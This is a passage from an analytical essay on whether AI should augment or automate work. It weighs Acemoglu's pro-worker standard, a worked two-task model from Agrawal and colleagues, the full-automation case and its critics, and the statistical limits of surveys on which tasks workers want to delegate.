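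Developers build what such managers will pay for. The leading AI firms have also become good at making and selling automation software, so continuing is easier than changing course. Start-ups that hope to sell to those firms have reason to follow them. Acemoglu and colleagues call this path dependence, and think the ideal of artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities, reinforces it. Many AI researchers regard building such machines as their field's highest goal, and a company that expects them within a few years may see no point in building tools for human experts.

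Acemoglu and colleagues believe general AI is a long way off. They also argue that AI suits collaboration better than automation, because a tool has to be nearly flawless to work alone but not to advise an expert. This argument weakens as agents become more reliable. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026), recorded in July, Acemoglu said models had advanced faster than he expected in 2024, though useful applications had been slow to follow.

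The economist Joshua Gans was not persuaded that there is a market failure. Economists recognised fossil fuels as a problem because nobody was paying for the pollution, and he wanted to know what the market for AI fails to price. One answer, from Brynjolfsson, is that when people lose work, their families and communities bear costs that the employer does not pay. That is a reason to discourage layoffs, but it doesn't help anyone decide which tools to build. The example of the machine that lowers output and raises profit is a better answer to Gans, because it shows how a company could choose the wrong technology even by the standard of efficiency. The essay leaves open how often companies do so.

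### The objection that expertise is valuable because it is scarce

Gans has a more basic objection to the definition, which requires a pro-worker tool to expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable. But expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that spreads an ability makes it less scarce.

Gans compares this to education. People who could read and write did very well when few others could. Schools ended that advantage by teaching everyone, but nobody concludes that universal education was bad for workers. As a teacher, Gans had always thought levelling expertise was plainly good, and he was surprised to find it classed as ambiguous.

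He also points out that workers as a group could lose income, much as an industry earns less in total once a monopoly ends. Suppose 100 certified mechanics earn $80,000 each and 100 warehouse workers earn $40,000 each, for a total of $12 million. A new tool lets all 200 work as mechanics, and pay settles at $55,000. The former warehouse workers each gain $15,000, the original mechanics each lose $25,000, and the total falls to $11 million. If airlines wanted enough extra maintenance to keep pay at $65,000, the total would rise to $13 million.

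Acemoglu and colleagues already accept most of this. They call levelling tools "a mixed bag for workers", and note that such tools can lower prices and open good jobs to novices. They also accept that a tool with which anyone could do anything would destroy the scarcity value of labour. Their definition isn't strictly contradictory either, because a skill can become both more common and better paid if demand for it grows faster than the number of people who have it. This is why they care so much about new tasks.

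The essay doesn't explain how to weigh the gains and losses when a tool helps some workers at the expense of others. If newcomers greatly outnumber the experts they compete with, and were poorer to begin with, many people would call the tool pro-worker even though it lowers the price of the skill. The essay seems to accept some of this reasoning, since it also favours looser occupational licensing, which would expose doctors to more competition from nurses. In the July interview, Acemoglu described pro-worker AI as AI that lets workers do "new or more sophisticated things", and mentioned nurses who can now do much more. A nurse who takes over some of a doctor's diagnoses is doing something more sophisticated, but by the essay's categories this is levelling, which has an ambiguous effect on workers.

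It is also unclear how far AI narrows the gap between novices and experts in practice. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier* (2025) accepts the evidence that AI narrows performance gaps on routine tasks, but proposes that it increases experts' advantage on complex ones. Nobody can test this properly until researchers agree on how to measure complexity and expertise. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) is a small study of 20 professionals who thought aloud while analysing data with an agent. Novices tended to accept the agent's output and paste it in, while experts broke up the plan, steered the agent and questioned its output. Expertise had more effect on whether the result was valid and whether the worker could defend it than on whether it looked complete.

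If that pattern holds more widely, experts will remain valuable wherever somebody checks the work. But an employer who can't tell a valid analysis from one that only looks complete may hire the cheaper person, and the expert's pay could then fall even though the agent hasn't replaced the expertise.

### Where this standard parts from workers' wishes

The two approaches often recommend the same agent. Workers most want to hand over scheduling and record-keeping, which take little expertise, and doing so leaves more time for the work that only they can do. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises research by Autor and Thompson suggesting that automating inexpert tasks raises wages but also narrows access to the job. Workers sometimes see the economic difference between automating inexpert and expert tasks. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved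 them typing, but in 2023 they went on strike partly over AI, which threatened to lower the market value of storytelling.

Workers may not notice a threat that develops slowly. Suppose a credit analyst asks for an agent to draft risk reports and spends two years correcting the drafts. The analyst enjoys the job more, and each correction teaches the agent a little more about judging a loan. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes how an employer's AI can absorb a worker's know-how and keep it available after the worker has left. When the analyst asks for a raise, the bank may find that someone with less training can do the job with the agent's help. The analyst made every correction voluntarily and would have reported being satisfied in a survey. Brynjolfsson's worry about knowledge could therefore apply even to agents that workers ask for.

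A tool can also raise pay and still be unpopular. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that some workers will resist pro-worker tools because they would have to acquire new expertise and change their habits. A mechanic who likes working on airliners might not want to spend evenings in a spacecraft simulator, even if working on spacecraft paid much better. Someone who takes workers' wishes seriously could accept the mechanic's refusal as reasonable, but by the expertise standard it is an obstacle to a good technology.

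Surveys of which tasks workers want to delegate are also limited because they cover only tasks that people already do. Nobody could have discovered fibre-optic installation by asking electricians in 1960 which tasks they wanted to be rid of. The surveys can identify work to remove, but the only technology that Acemoglu and colleagues call unambiguously pro-worker is the kind that creates new tasks. To create new tasks, developers would have to ask workers what they would like to be able to do, and then find out whether anyone would pay for it.

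The expertise standard has less to offer people whose jobs need little expertise. *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), from the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, objects that Acemoglu and colleagues would protect jobs that many people find miserable. It cites low job satisfaction among cashiers, hand packers and telemarketers, and argues that machines should do more of this work so that people can move to something better. The objection is partly unfair, since Acemoglu and colleagues do not oppose automation and recognise that automating an easily learned task destroys little expertise. But ITIF is right that the value of a skill is a poor measure of whether a job is worth keeping. It is less convincing when it treats dissatisfaction as a reason to automate the whole job, because someone who wants a machine to do the packing may also need the wages.

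## The case against preferring augmentation to automation

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue in *The Turing Transformation* that automating a rare skill can help more workers than it hurts. People who have the skill may lose their advantage, but others can then do jobs that used to require it. They see nothing wrong with building machines that imitate people, and would judge each machine by its effects on jobs, pay and inequality. The founders of the start-up Mechanize go much further. They want AI to do all human work, and they regard tools that only help workers as a temporary stage.

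### A model with two tasks

Agrawal and colleagues took a model of Acemoglu's and added more workers to it. In the model, a product requires two tasks, and output (Y) is the smaller of the two tasks' outputs:

Y = min(y₁, y₂)

At a bank, task 1 might be judging how risky a loan is, and task 2 might be dealing with the customer. If the staff judge five loans but deal with only three customers, the bank can make only three loans. The model also needs these assumptions:

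- **Worker supply (α):** there are α workers for every worker who has the skill for task 1. If α is 3, each skilled worker has two unskilled counterparts.
- **Time:** everyone has two hours. Anyone can do one unit of task 2 in an hour, but only skilled workers can do one unit of task 1. The others are so slow at task 1 that hiring them for it would lose money.
- **Outside wage (w):** anyone can earn w an hour by working for themselves.
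- **Coordination loss (β):** output falls by this share when the same person no longer does both tasks. Someone who judges loans without ever talking to customers may miss something important.
- **Cost of AI (c):** an AI system can do task 1 for c per unit, measured in units of the product.

Suppose α = 3, β = 0.3, c = 0.3 and w = 0.4.

1. Without AI, the skilled worker spends an hour on each task and produces 1 unit. They could earn 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 elsewhere, so their pay is somewhere between 0.8 and 1, depending on how well they bargain. The two unskilled workers earn 0.8 each from self-employment.
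2. The firm could instead give task 1 to the skilled worker and task 2 to an unskilled one. Together they would produce 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. But they could earn 1.6 elsewhere, so the firm doesn't do this.
3. With AI doing task 1, all three workers can spend both hours on task 2. They produce 3 × 2 × 0.7 = 4.2 units.
4. The AI costs 4.2 × 0.3 = 1.26, which leaves 2.94 for wages and profit.
5. The three workers could earn only 2.4 elsewhere, so the firm can afford to hire them all. If firms compete hard enough for workers, wages take the whole 2.94, or 0.98 per worker.

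Employment in the sector rises from 1 to 3, and its labour income rises from between 0.8 and 1 to 2.94. Most of that increase replaces the 1.6 that the two workers who join the sector used to earn in self-employment. The three workers together earned up to 2.6 before, so their combined gain could be as little as 13%. Each unskilled worker gains 0.18, while a skilled worker who used to earn 1 loses 0.02 and no longer earns more than the others.

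When Agrawal and colleagues work out whether firms will adopt the AI, they overlook this 1.6 and compare 2.94 with 1 instead of with 2.6. The answer is the same with these numbers, but in a closer case their test would favour an AI system that left everybody slightly worse off.

The 2.94 is also the best possible result for workers. If firms could hire everyone at the outside wage, workers would get 2.4, the unskilled would gain nothing and the skilled worker would lose up to 0.2. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the owners of the AI might have enough market power to keep the benefits. Raising the price c from 0.3 to 0.38 would be enough to leave workers and firms with about 2.6 between them, no more than they had without the AI.

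The model also assumes that the product's price stays the same while output more than quadruples. If the price fell by about 18%, the 2.94 would be worth only the 2.4 that workers could earn elsewhere. The hopeful result therefore fits poorly unless customers would buy a lot more of the product.

### When there are no outsiders to help

The gain disappears if α = 1, meaning all workers are skilled. With AI, one worker produces 1.4 units and the AI costs 0.42, which leaves 0.98, slightly less than the 1 unit the worker produced alone. Nobody new gets a job. Acemoglu originally assumed this case, and Agrawal and colleagues accept that it can lead to the Turing Trap, in which AI that imitates people leaves them with less bargaining power.

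The AI can lower the worker's pay even if the firm never buys it. Suppose the worker had bargained for a wage of 1. The firm can now threaten to automate task 1 and pay the outside wage of 0.8 for task 2, which would leave it a profit of 0.18. To keep the firm from automating, the worker has to accept a wage of 0.82 or less. A study that looked only for automated tasks and layoffs would miss this harm because neither has occurred.

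This threat works only if the firm could get someone to do task 2 for about 0.8. If competition pushed the wage up to 0.98, as in the hopeful version with three workers, the firm would earn nothing by automating. So the most hopeful result and the most worrying one depend on opposite assumptions about wages. Agrawal and colleagues chose not to model the bargaining, which keeps the model simple but leaves out much of what Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson worry about.

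But the case with no outsiders is extreme. With these numbers, and with workers getting the whole benefit, total income rises if there is more than one unskilled worker for every nine skilled ones. It is harder to tell how many people are outsiders in the model's sense, meaning that they could do the job well if a machine did the one part they can't. For example, a nurse with an excellent diagnostic tool may still lack the legal authority to prescribe the treatment.

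### Taxi drivers and their phones

Agrawal and colleagues' main example is taxi driving, in which task 1 is finding the way and task 2 is driving the car. Since 1865, London taxi drivers have had to pass a test of their knowledge of the city's streets, and most study for three or four years. A phone now finds the route for free. This is plainly automation, because the phone does what the driver's memory did, and taxi drivers' wages have fallen.

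Many people could drive but had never learned the streets, and they gained a new way to earn money. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and Agrawal and colleagues write that more than ten times as many people now drive for Uber alone. That comparison is rough, since someone who drives two evenings a week counts as much as a full-time taxi driver. (The 780,000 drivers that Acemoglu and colleagues report for 2018 probably include many people outside the traditional trade.)

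Acemoglu and colleagues don't count ride-hailing as pro-worker, but they largely agree with this account of who gained and who lost. The disagreement is about how to weigh a small opportunity for many people against a large loss for a few.

Agrawal and colleagues do offer a rule for this, which favours automating the skills of people who are already doing well and augmenting the work of people on lower wages. Taxi drivers fit the rule poorly, because in the United States they earned only about two thirds of the average wage in 2000, before the apps arrived. Medicine fits better. In 2021 the country had 3 million jobs for registered nurses and 760,000 for physicians and surgeons, whose median income was above $200,000. If AI could diagnose illness, nurses might take on work that only doctors can do now. But this was a prediction, whereas the change to taxi driving has already happened.

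Agrawal and colleagues also argue that augmentation can increase inequality. Personal computers came out of Engelbart's tradition of extending human abilities, yet they mostly helped educated people who were already well paid, and they displaced workers in bookkeeping, clerical work and manufacturing. Agrawal and colleagues admit that many people would call this automation, and for the bookkeepers it plainly was. The example is therefore weak evidence that augmentation harms workers, but it is good evidence that the same software can automate one person's task and augment another's job.

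Developers choose what to build years before anyone can measure the effect on wages, so it is hard for them to judge agents by their outcomes. But they can see right away whether an agent replaces a person at a task, so the distinction between augmentation and automation might still be useful as a rough warning. Agrawal and colleagues suggest instead looking for skills that earn unusually high incomes and building machines that let many more people benefit from them. Developers could also apply that test in advance, but they would have to know who is waiting to use the skill and whether customers want more of the product.

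### A screening system that did both

A Swedish trial shows how poorly the labels "augmentation" and "automation" can fit a single system. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each scan. With AI, the system determined whether one or two radiologists read a scan, and highlighted anything suspicious for them.

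Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods were equally good at clearing healthy women. Slightly fewer women in the AI group developed a cancer that screening had missed (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

The radiologists also did 44.2% less reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same trial, counted 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without, or about 1.15 readings per woman instead of 2.07. For most women, the AI made the second reading unnecessary, which is automation, and helped the remaining radiologist see more, which is augmentation.

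The effect on radiologists depends on how much other work is waiting for them. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* mentions staff shortages as a reason to adopt the system, and AJMC, a US health-care journal, quotes Gommers as saying it could free radiologists for other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. A hospital with plenty of radiologists could use the same system to employ fewer of them. Patients would benefit from better detection either way, which is a good reason not to judge an agent only by its effect on the people whose work it changes.

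### The argument for automating everything

In Agrawal and colleagues' example, workers gain because they still have task 2 to do. If AI did that too, they would need other work, and if AI could do everything, there might be little paid work left. Mechanize's founders are trying to build an economy in which machines do all the work. The company's launch announcement, which Zvi quotes in *You Better Mechanize*, promised simulated workplaces and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy".

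In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) point out that a vacuum cleaner still needs a person in each room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once without people. They think the same applies to almost every job, so agents that replace workers will eventually outcompete tools that help them. In their view, AI augments people today only because it can't yet do the whole job.

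They also think nobody can prevent this. Different people often invent the same thing at nearly the same time, as Bell and Gray did with the telephone, and a country that turned down advanced AI would fall far behind the others. They accept that societies can restrict technologies that, like nuclear power, have good substitutes, but they expect AI to have none.

The case for full automation starts with the prospect of cheaper goods, faster growth and medical cures. *Life after work* (2025) concedes that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive, but expects people to live much better on investments, property and government payments. It cites child labour as a precedent. As machines made families richer, parents could afford to stop sending children to work, and children went to school and played instead. The paper suggests that people may one day think about adult labour the way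 they now think about child labour.

They estimate that if the US economy grew tenfold and tax revenue grew in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult an average of more than $150,000 a year. Anyone who wants to keep people in work for its own sake has to explain why that is worth giving up so much leisure, and perhaps the cures too.

Some economic models support parts of this. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) uses US data to estimate that further automation would raise average wages, even as workers' share of national income fell. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy where computers can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. He finds that total wages end up at least as high as before AI, because the AI economy has to pay workers at least what they could earn by going on as they do now in a separate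 zone without AI.

But wages then stop growing. No employer will pay a person more than it costs to do the same work by computer, so nearly all the growth goes to the owners of computing power. Suppose workers and those owners each start with an income of 100, and the owners' income doubles every ten years. After 70 years the owners receive 12,800 and the workers still receive 100, which is less than 1% of the total.

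Restrepo admits that his argument fails if the AI economy uses up something scarce that people also need. Barnett expects this to happen in the long run, with land and energy as the limits. Workers in the separate zone would need farmland and electricity, and data centres might outbid them for both. Economists can therefore agree that AI will do all the work and still disagree about whether people could live on their wages.

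### Is it inevitable?

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that people have steered technology before. Renewable energy once cost far more than fossil fuels, and governments subsidised it until it could compete. He thinks tools for workers could improve in a similar way. He argues that many more people want to stay employable than there are companies that want to automate, and that serving more customers gives developers faster feedback. Drago has a commercial interest too, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building AI models that each serve one person. He concedes that this market would shrink if its customers lost their incomes.

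Drago points out that a company that really thought its goal was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit engineers to achieve it. This is a little unfair, since Barnett and colleagues claim only that people can bring the date forward. But the date matters a great deal to a 45-year-old credit analyst, and it determines whether governments have time to prepare. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects full automation to be a long way off but still wants institutions to start catching up now.

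Competition may make automation hard to stop even if it benefits no one. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models competing firms that automate more than is best for their workers or even their shareholders, and the loss grows with the number of competitors. If firms behave this way, the fact that they will automate is no evidence that automation will make society, or even business, richer.

### Who would share the wealth?

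The strongest reply to Mechanize is that people may lose their political power along with their jobs. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare advanced AI to oil. A government that depends on taxing its workers has good reason to pay for schools and roads, because they make those workers more productive, but a government that gets its money from oil has much less reason to do so. They fear that once the money comes from AI, governments and companies "will lose their incentives to invest in people".

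Barnett and colleagues cite Qatar as an encouraging example. Its citizens make up about 6% of the workforce and can retire at 50 on pensions of at least $5,700 a month. Drago answers that in many other oil states the rulers kept the money. Even Qatar gives few welfare benefits to the migrants who make up the rest of its workforce. In Barnett and colleagues' comparison, robots take the migrants' place, but most people alive today are not citizens of the countries where the leading AI companies are based. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses a job to an American AI agent can't vote in American elections for a share of the profits.

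The founders have a better case within rich democracies. Retired people receive some of the largest government payments although few employers need them, so being needed at work is not the only source of power. Barnett and colleagues also observe that rich people have failed to abolish progressive taxes, and that social spending has grown for a century, to between 15% and 35% of GDP in developed countries. But all of this happened while most adults worked and could go on strike. Nobody knows whether voters could keep those payments in a country where the owners of AI supplied nearly all the income.

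The $150,000 pension also needs a new source of money. The United States funds Social Security mainly through a tax on wages, and the founders expect wages to collapse. Congress would have to tax capital much more heavily, and the owners of that capital could oppose the tax with more money than any lobby in history has had.

Without such taxes, the gains would be shared very unequally. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains that the ability to work is spread fairly evenly, because nobody can accumulate extra brains, while a small group owns most of the capital. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy where automation increases total consumption but low-skilled people with little savings consume less. In one version of the model, a tax high enough to eliminate automation would cut total consumption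 by about 15%. It would be better to automate and share the proceeds, as the founders hope, but only if the proceeds are in fact shared.

The founders acknowledge that people who own almost nothing could end up destitute, but call the risk "quite small" for citizens of rich democracies. Earlier in 2025, Barnett put the chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years at roughly one in three, and wrote that people might also lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Workers who give up their bargaining power before governments have agreed on a replacement would be taking that risk without any guarantee.

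### What else work provides

Even a generous income might not replace everything people get from a job. Spencer's *Envisioning the Future of Work* (2026) contrasts mainstream economists, who see work as meaningful and want technology to complement it, with "post-work" writers, who think work under capitalism is always meaningless and want machines to do it all. Both views of work are too general, because a payroll clerk may find correcting old errors meaningless and still value being the person colleagues come to when their pay is wrong.

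Barnett and colleagues would say that this clerk could find better company and better puzzles in a life of leisure. Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes a growing consensus that relationships are what people will have left when machines do everything else. But unlike a job, a hobby usually has nobody depending on it. Restrepo writes that if half the population stopped working in his AI economy, "no one would notice", and he asks whether people would still find work meaningful. This objection about meaning is weaker than the one about power, because people can learn to live differently, and many retired people are happy. It is also hard to make to someone whose job is miserable.

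Some paid work might survive anyway. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that customers want some goods, such as concerts, partly because a person provides them. A pianist could therefore keep a paying audience after machines play just as well, but a credit analyst probably wouldn't have this protection, because few borrowers care whether a person calculated their ratios.

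## What surveys of the wish to delegate measure

Most of the evidence about which tasks workers want to delegate to AI agents comes from ratings on a five-point scale. The results depend heavily on how researchers word the questions and how many people rate each task.

### What WORKBank asked

Shao and colleagues asked workers, "If an AI can do this task for you completely ..." Having workers assume that the agent works is a sensible way to separate what they want from what the technology can do, which the AI experts rated. But workers who want an agent under that assumption can still refuse one that makes mistakes. A credit analyst who answers 5 for calculating ratios might change their mind if the agent got one ratio in fifty wrong and they had to find it.

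On the answer scale, the options from "not at all" to "a lot" describe how strongly someone wants the agent, but the top option, "entirely", sounds more like how much of the task it should do. An analyst who badly wants an agent to write only the first half of a risk report has no obvious option to choose.

Workers could choose only from reasons in favour of automation. Shao and colleagues can therefore give percentages for why people want to delegate a task, but must rely on the spoken interviews for why others would rather keep it.

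A more serious problem is that Shao and colleagues report answers on the Human Agency Scale as the level of involvement workers desire, although the question was about what the task requires. They asked "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" to complete the task effectively. An analyst who hates writing risk reports might still answer "considerable" because they doubt that an agent could manage alone, while another who loves writing them might answer "none" despite not wanting to hand the work over.

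The survey is therefore weak evidence that workers want an equal partnership with agents, and so is the finding that workers often chose a higher level of involvement than the experts did. Shao and colleagues think this gap could lead to friction as agents improve. But the gap may only reflect a disagreement about what agents can do, which a good demonstration might resolve.

### What an average hides

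Shao and colleagues count a task as one that workers want to automate if its average rating is above 3. But 3 means "moderately" and 2 means "slightly", so 3 is not a neutral point between wanting an agent and not wanting one. The share of tasks that qualify depends heavily on the cut-off, with about 94% averaging above 2 but only 7.1% reaching 4. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), which uses the same ratings as a proxy for workers' welfare, sets the cut-off at 3.5, so a task that averages 3.3 would meet only Shao and colleagues' cut-off.

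An average can also hide a disagreement. Eight payroll clerks average 3 if they all answer 3, or if four answer 1 and four answer 5. An employer could give everyone the same agent in the first case, but in the second it would do better to let each clerk decide whether to use it.

Chance is another problem because so few people rated each task. Shao and colleagues collected 7,016 ratings before they dropped the smaller occupations, so the 844 tasks have at most about eight ratings each on average. Suppose the ratings of a task have a standard deviation of 1.2, meaning that they typically lie about 1.2 points from their average. The margin of error for a 95% interval is then

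1.96 × 1.2 / √8 ≈ 0.8

If a task with eight ratings averages 3.5, the true average among everyone who does it could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 4.3. Many tasks therefore can't be placed securely above or below 3. Some had fewer than eight ratings, or only slightly more. For instance, the survey included 11 court clerks, and their average of 4.33 for telling people when to appear in court is possible only if three, six or nine of them rated the task.

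Shao and colleagues also estimated that, after allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the remaining variation in ratings. In their model, real differences between tasks have a variance of 0.066, and individual answers about the same task have a variance of 1.254. Averaging eight answers reduces the second variance to 1.254 / 8, or about 0.157. Real differences then make up 0.066 / (0.066 + 0.157), or about 30%, of the variation between task averages, and chance makes up the other 70%.

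This matters most for the tasks at the top and bottom of the list, which are partly there by luck. Logistics analysts rated predicting supply operations 2.83 points higher than contacting vendors. They probably do prefer to delegate the predictions, but if only 30% of that gap is real, a better estimate of the difference is about 0.85 points.

The result also depends on who rated the task. Workers earning $30,000 to $60,000 gave ratings about 0.28 points higher than otherwise similar workers who earned less. That gap is similar in size to the typical difference between tasks in the same model, which is about 0.26 points.

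As a check, Shao and colleagues repeated the analysis with 238 tasks on which workers mostly agreed and whose averages were far from the overall mean. Differences between tasks explained 40% of the variation in this subset, but choosing tasks on which people agree is bound to raise that figure. The share of tasks in each of the four zones hardly changed, which is more reassuring, although it doesn't show that each task is in the right zone, since mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out.

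Patterns across many tasks are more trustworthy than ratings of single tasks because much of the chance error averages out. Workers in arts and design are probably less keen to delegate than most, and record-keeping is probably among the tasks people most want to hand over. A research funder could reasonably use WORKBank to compare whole fields, but not to choose between two tasks rated 2.8 and 3.2.

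The experts' ratings are also uncertain. Shao and colleagues measured agreement between experts with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is how far apart experts are when they rate the same task. Expected disagreement is how far apart two ratings drawn at random from the whole set would be. The experts' scores of just over 0.5 therefore mean that they disagreed nearly half as much as random ratings would. Krippendorff regarded about 0.67 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Random error in both sets of ratings may also help explain why workers' wishes and agents' abilities look almost unrelated, because it pulls the correlation towards zero.

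### Pointless tasks and trusted agents

Two surveys from 2026 looked at why people want to delegate some tasks and keep others. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US workers, who gave 620 ratings of 171 tasks they knew well. The survey used WORKBank's question about the desire to delegate and added five statements based on David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". These covered, for example, whether a task felt pointless and whether anything important would change if the worker stopped doing it.

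The answers to the five statements were similar enough to combine into one score for pointlessness. Processing loan applications, for example, scored high, and planning fundraising events scored low. When the score rose by one standard deviation, the desire to delegate rose by 0.39 points on the five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.48.

The model controls for the task each person rated, so it largely compares people who do the same task. Of two people who process loan applications, the one who finds the work pointless is likely to want an agent more. That is a good reason to ask individual workers instead of relying on the average for their occupation. But each person gave both answers in one sitting, and someone fed up with their job may call every task pointless and want to hand them all off. A task that bores a worker can also still matter to other people, as loan processing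 does to applicants.

Ghia and colleagues also reused WORKBank's question about collaboration, but they treated the answers as beliefs about how much human involvement a task requires, which fits the question's wording better. Workers thought pointless tasks needed less involvement, which may be another reason they were willing to delegate them. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) draws on the same 202 workers, so it isn't independent confirmation.

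Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults about 45 scenarios. Each person considered nine, one from each area of life, such as travel, personal finance or professional work. The researchers asked how much of the task people would want an AI to do, from "none" to "the entire amount", if the AI could do all of it. Unlike WORKBank's question, this one separates how much people want an agent to do from how strongly they want one. For tasks at work, the average was just below "a moderate amount", and only 11.1% of answers were "the entire amount".

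Trust in the agent had the strongest link with the wish to delegate, which was 0.47 points higher for each extra point of trust on a five-point scale. The wish to delegate was 0.16 points higher among people who had already used AI for the task, and 0.07 points higher for each extra point of expected savings. These are only associations, and people who like delegating may have been more likely to try AI in the first place.

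The result for trust is a problem for any survey that asks people to imagine an agent that can do the whole task. If everyone accepted that assumption, doubts about competence should hardly affect their answers. Some people may have distrusted the agent for other reasons, such as whose interests it serves, but many were probably thinking of the AI they knew and the mistakes it made. Some of the same doubts probably affected WORKBank's ratings, which might change as people see better agents.

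Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some automation to describe how the AI should do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% included a request for help or advice, 48.0% included a request for the AI to do the task or take an action itself, and 25.6% included both. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues see a recurring preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the agent acts and the person keeps authority over important decisions.

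This is plausible, but only 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final say. The other respondents may have taken that authority for granted or not cared about it. The stronger finding is that, after controlling for trust and other factors, how much of a task people wanted to delegate was unrelated to how much collaboration they thought it needed. People may be happy to hand over most of the work and still expect to be involved, which a single scale from automation to augmentation can't capture.

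### Why usage data don't settle the matter

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, what people say they want, and revealed preferences, what their choices show they want. They often trust choices more, because choosing one thing means giving up another. On that view, the low use of Claude in the ten occupations whose workers most wanted to delegate counts against WORKBank. Those occupations accounted for little more than 1% of conversations with Claude.

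People's choices reveal their preferences only among the options they have. A payroll clerk whose employer doesn't allow chatbots near the payroll system hasn't turned down the chance to delegate. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) uses agent configurations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to estimate how far different occupations have adopted agents. Adoption depended more on whether current tools could handle an occupation's tasks than on its pay or education level, which suggests that the supply of capable tools matters a great deal. Payroll clerks are also unlikely to be on GitHub, whether or not they want to delegate.

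Anthropic reads too much into its usage data when it describes them as showing whether people "prefer to collaborate with, or delegate to, Claude". In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reported on an analysis of 207,049 sessions, which found that 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions were about data analysis. Scientists in a survey thought that generating ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results. Anthropic also estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on data analysis, so they may use Claude for it simply because they do so much of it. The session counts are therefore weak evidence of which tasks researchers would most like to be rid of.

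Workers also have reasons to hide or exaggerate their use of AI. In a survey reported by Fortune (2026), 13% admitted pretending to use an AI tool while doing the task by hand. Among those holding back from using AI, 45% said they feared becoming replaceable.

Surveys can identify tasks that workers want to delegate but no product can yet handle. Usage data show what people do when they have to put up with errors and awkward software. When the two disagree, the next step is to find out whether workers lack a suitable tool, permission to use it, or any real wish to delegate the task.

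### What workers assume about their jobs

Workers may also give strategic answers. In WORKBank, workers were less keen to delegate tasks when they worried more about losing their jobs (a rank correlation of −0.22) or enjoyed the task more (−0.28). Some of the worried workers may not have wanted the agent, while others may have wanted to be rid of the task but given a low rating to discourage anyone from building it. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have held back honest answers.

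Some evidence suggests that workers would behave this way. In the survey experiment in *Labor as Capital*, workers who learned that employers might use surveillance data to train AI said they would be less willing to document their work and more likely to evade monitoring. WORKBank asked people to explain how they do their three most time-consuming tasks, and a worried employee might want to withhold that knowledge.

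People who had never seen an agent do their work were also guessing what it would be like. WORKBank's answers date from early 2025, and agents have improved a lot since. Workers who gain experience with agents could become keener to delegate, or less keen if they find that checking an agent's work is more tedious than doing the task.

The samples probably lean towards people who are comfortable with technology. WORKBank's mix of industries resembles the US workforce, but most participants came from online platforms, and tax preparers who take online surveys may differ from those who don't. Wheeler and colleagues accepted only people who had used AI before. About 62% had a positive view of AI, and more than half used language models every day.

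None of these questions told workers what would happen to their pay or their job, and someone who wants to hand over a task on full pay may not want to if it means earning 5% less. Many people may have imagined keeping the same job and salary with one task fewer, which could be too optimistic. In 13 studies with 4,956 participants, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026, *The AI Penalty*) found that people consistently paid workers less if they used AI.

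### Putting a price on delegation

A better survey would make workers choose between jobs that differ in pay as well as in the work itself. In *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, Mas and Pallais (2017) offered job applicants at a US call centre choices between different wages and working arrangements. They estimated that the average applicant would give up 20% of their wages to avoid having an employer set their schedule at short notice, and 8% to work from home. Most would give up nothing for flexible hours, but a few valued them highly. A simple rating of how much people like flexibility would have missed most of this.

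Researchers could offer jobs with and without an agent in the same way. Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner (2026), in *Generative AI and Career Choices*, came close to this in a survey of 7,285 Swiss adolescents, most about 15 years old. Each chose three times between two hypothetical training programmes. The programmes led to occupations that differed in salary, the share of tasks done with generative AI, the risk that technology would replace the whole occupation within five years, and whether workers could continue their education.

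Gschwendt and colleagues found that how the adolescents valued using AI at work depended on the combination of conditions. On average, they wanted an extra 113 Swiss francs a month to accept an occupation where they would do 20 percentage points more of their tasks with AI, which suggests a mild dislike of it. The table shows how much they valued the additional AI use under different combinations, with a minus sign where they wanted compensation for it.

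| Risk of replacement | Continuing education | Value of 20 points more AI use, in francs a month |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | No | +101 |
| Unchanged | Yes | +157 |
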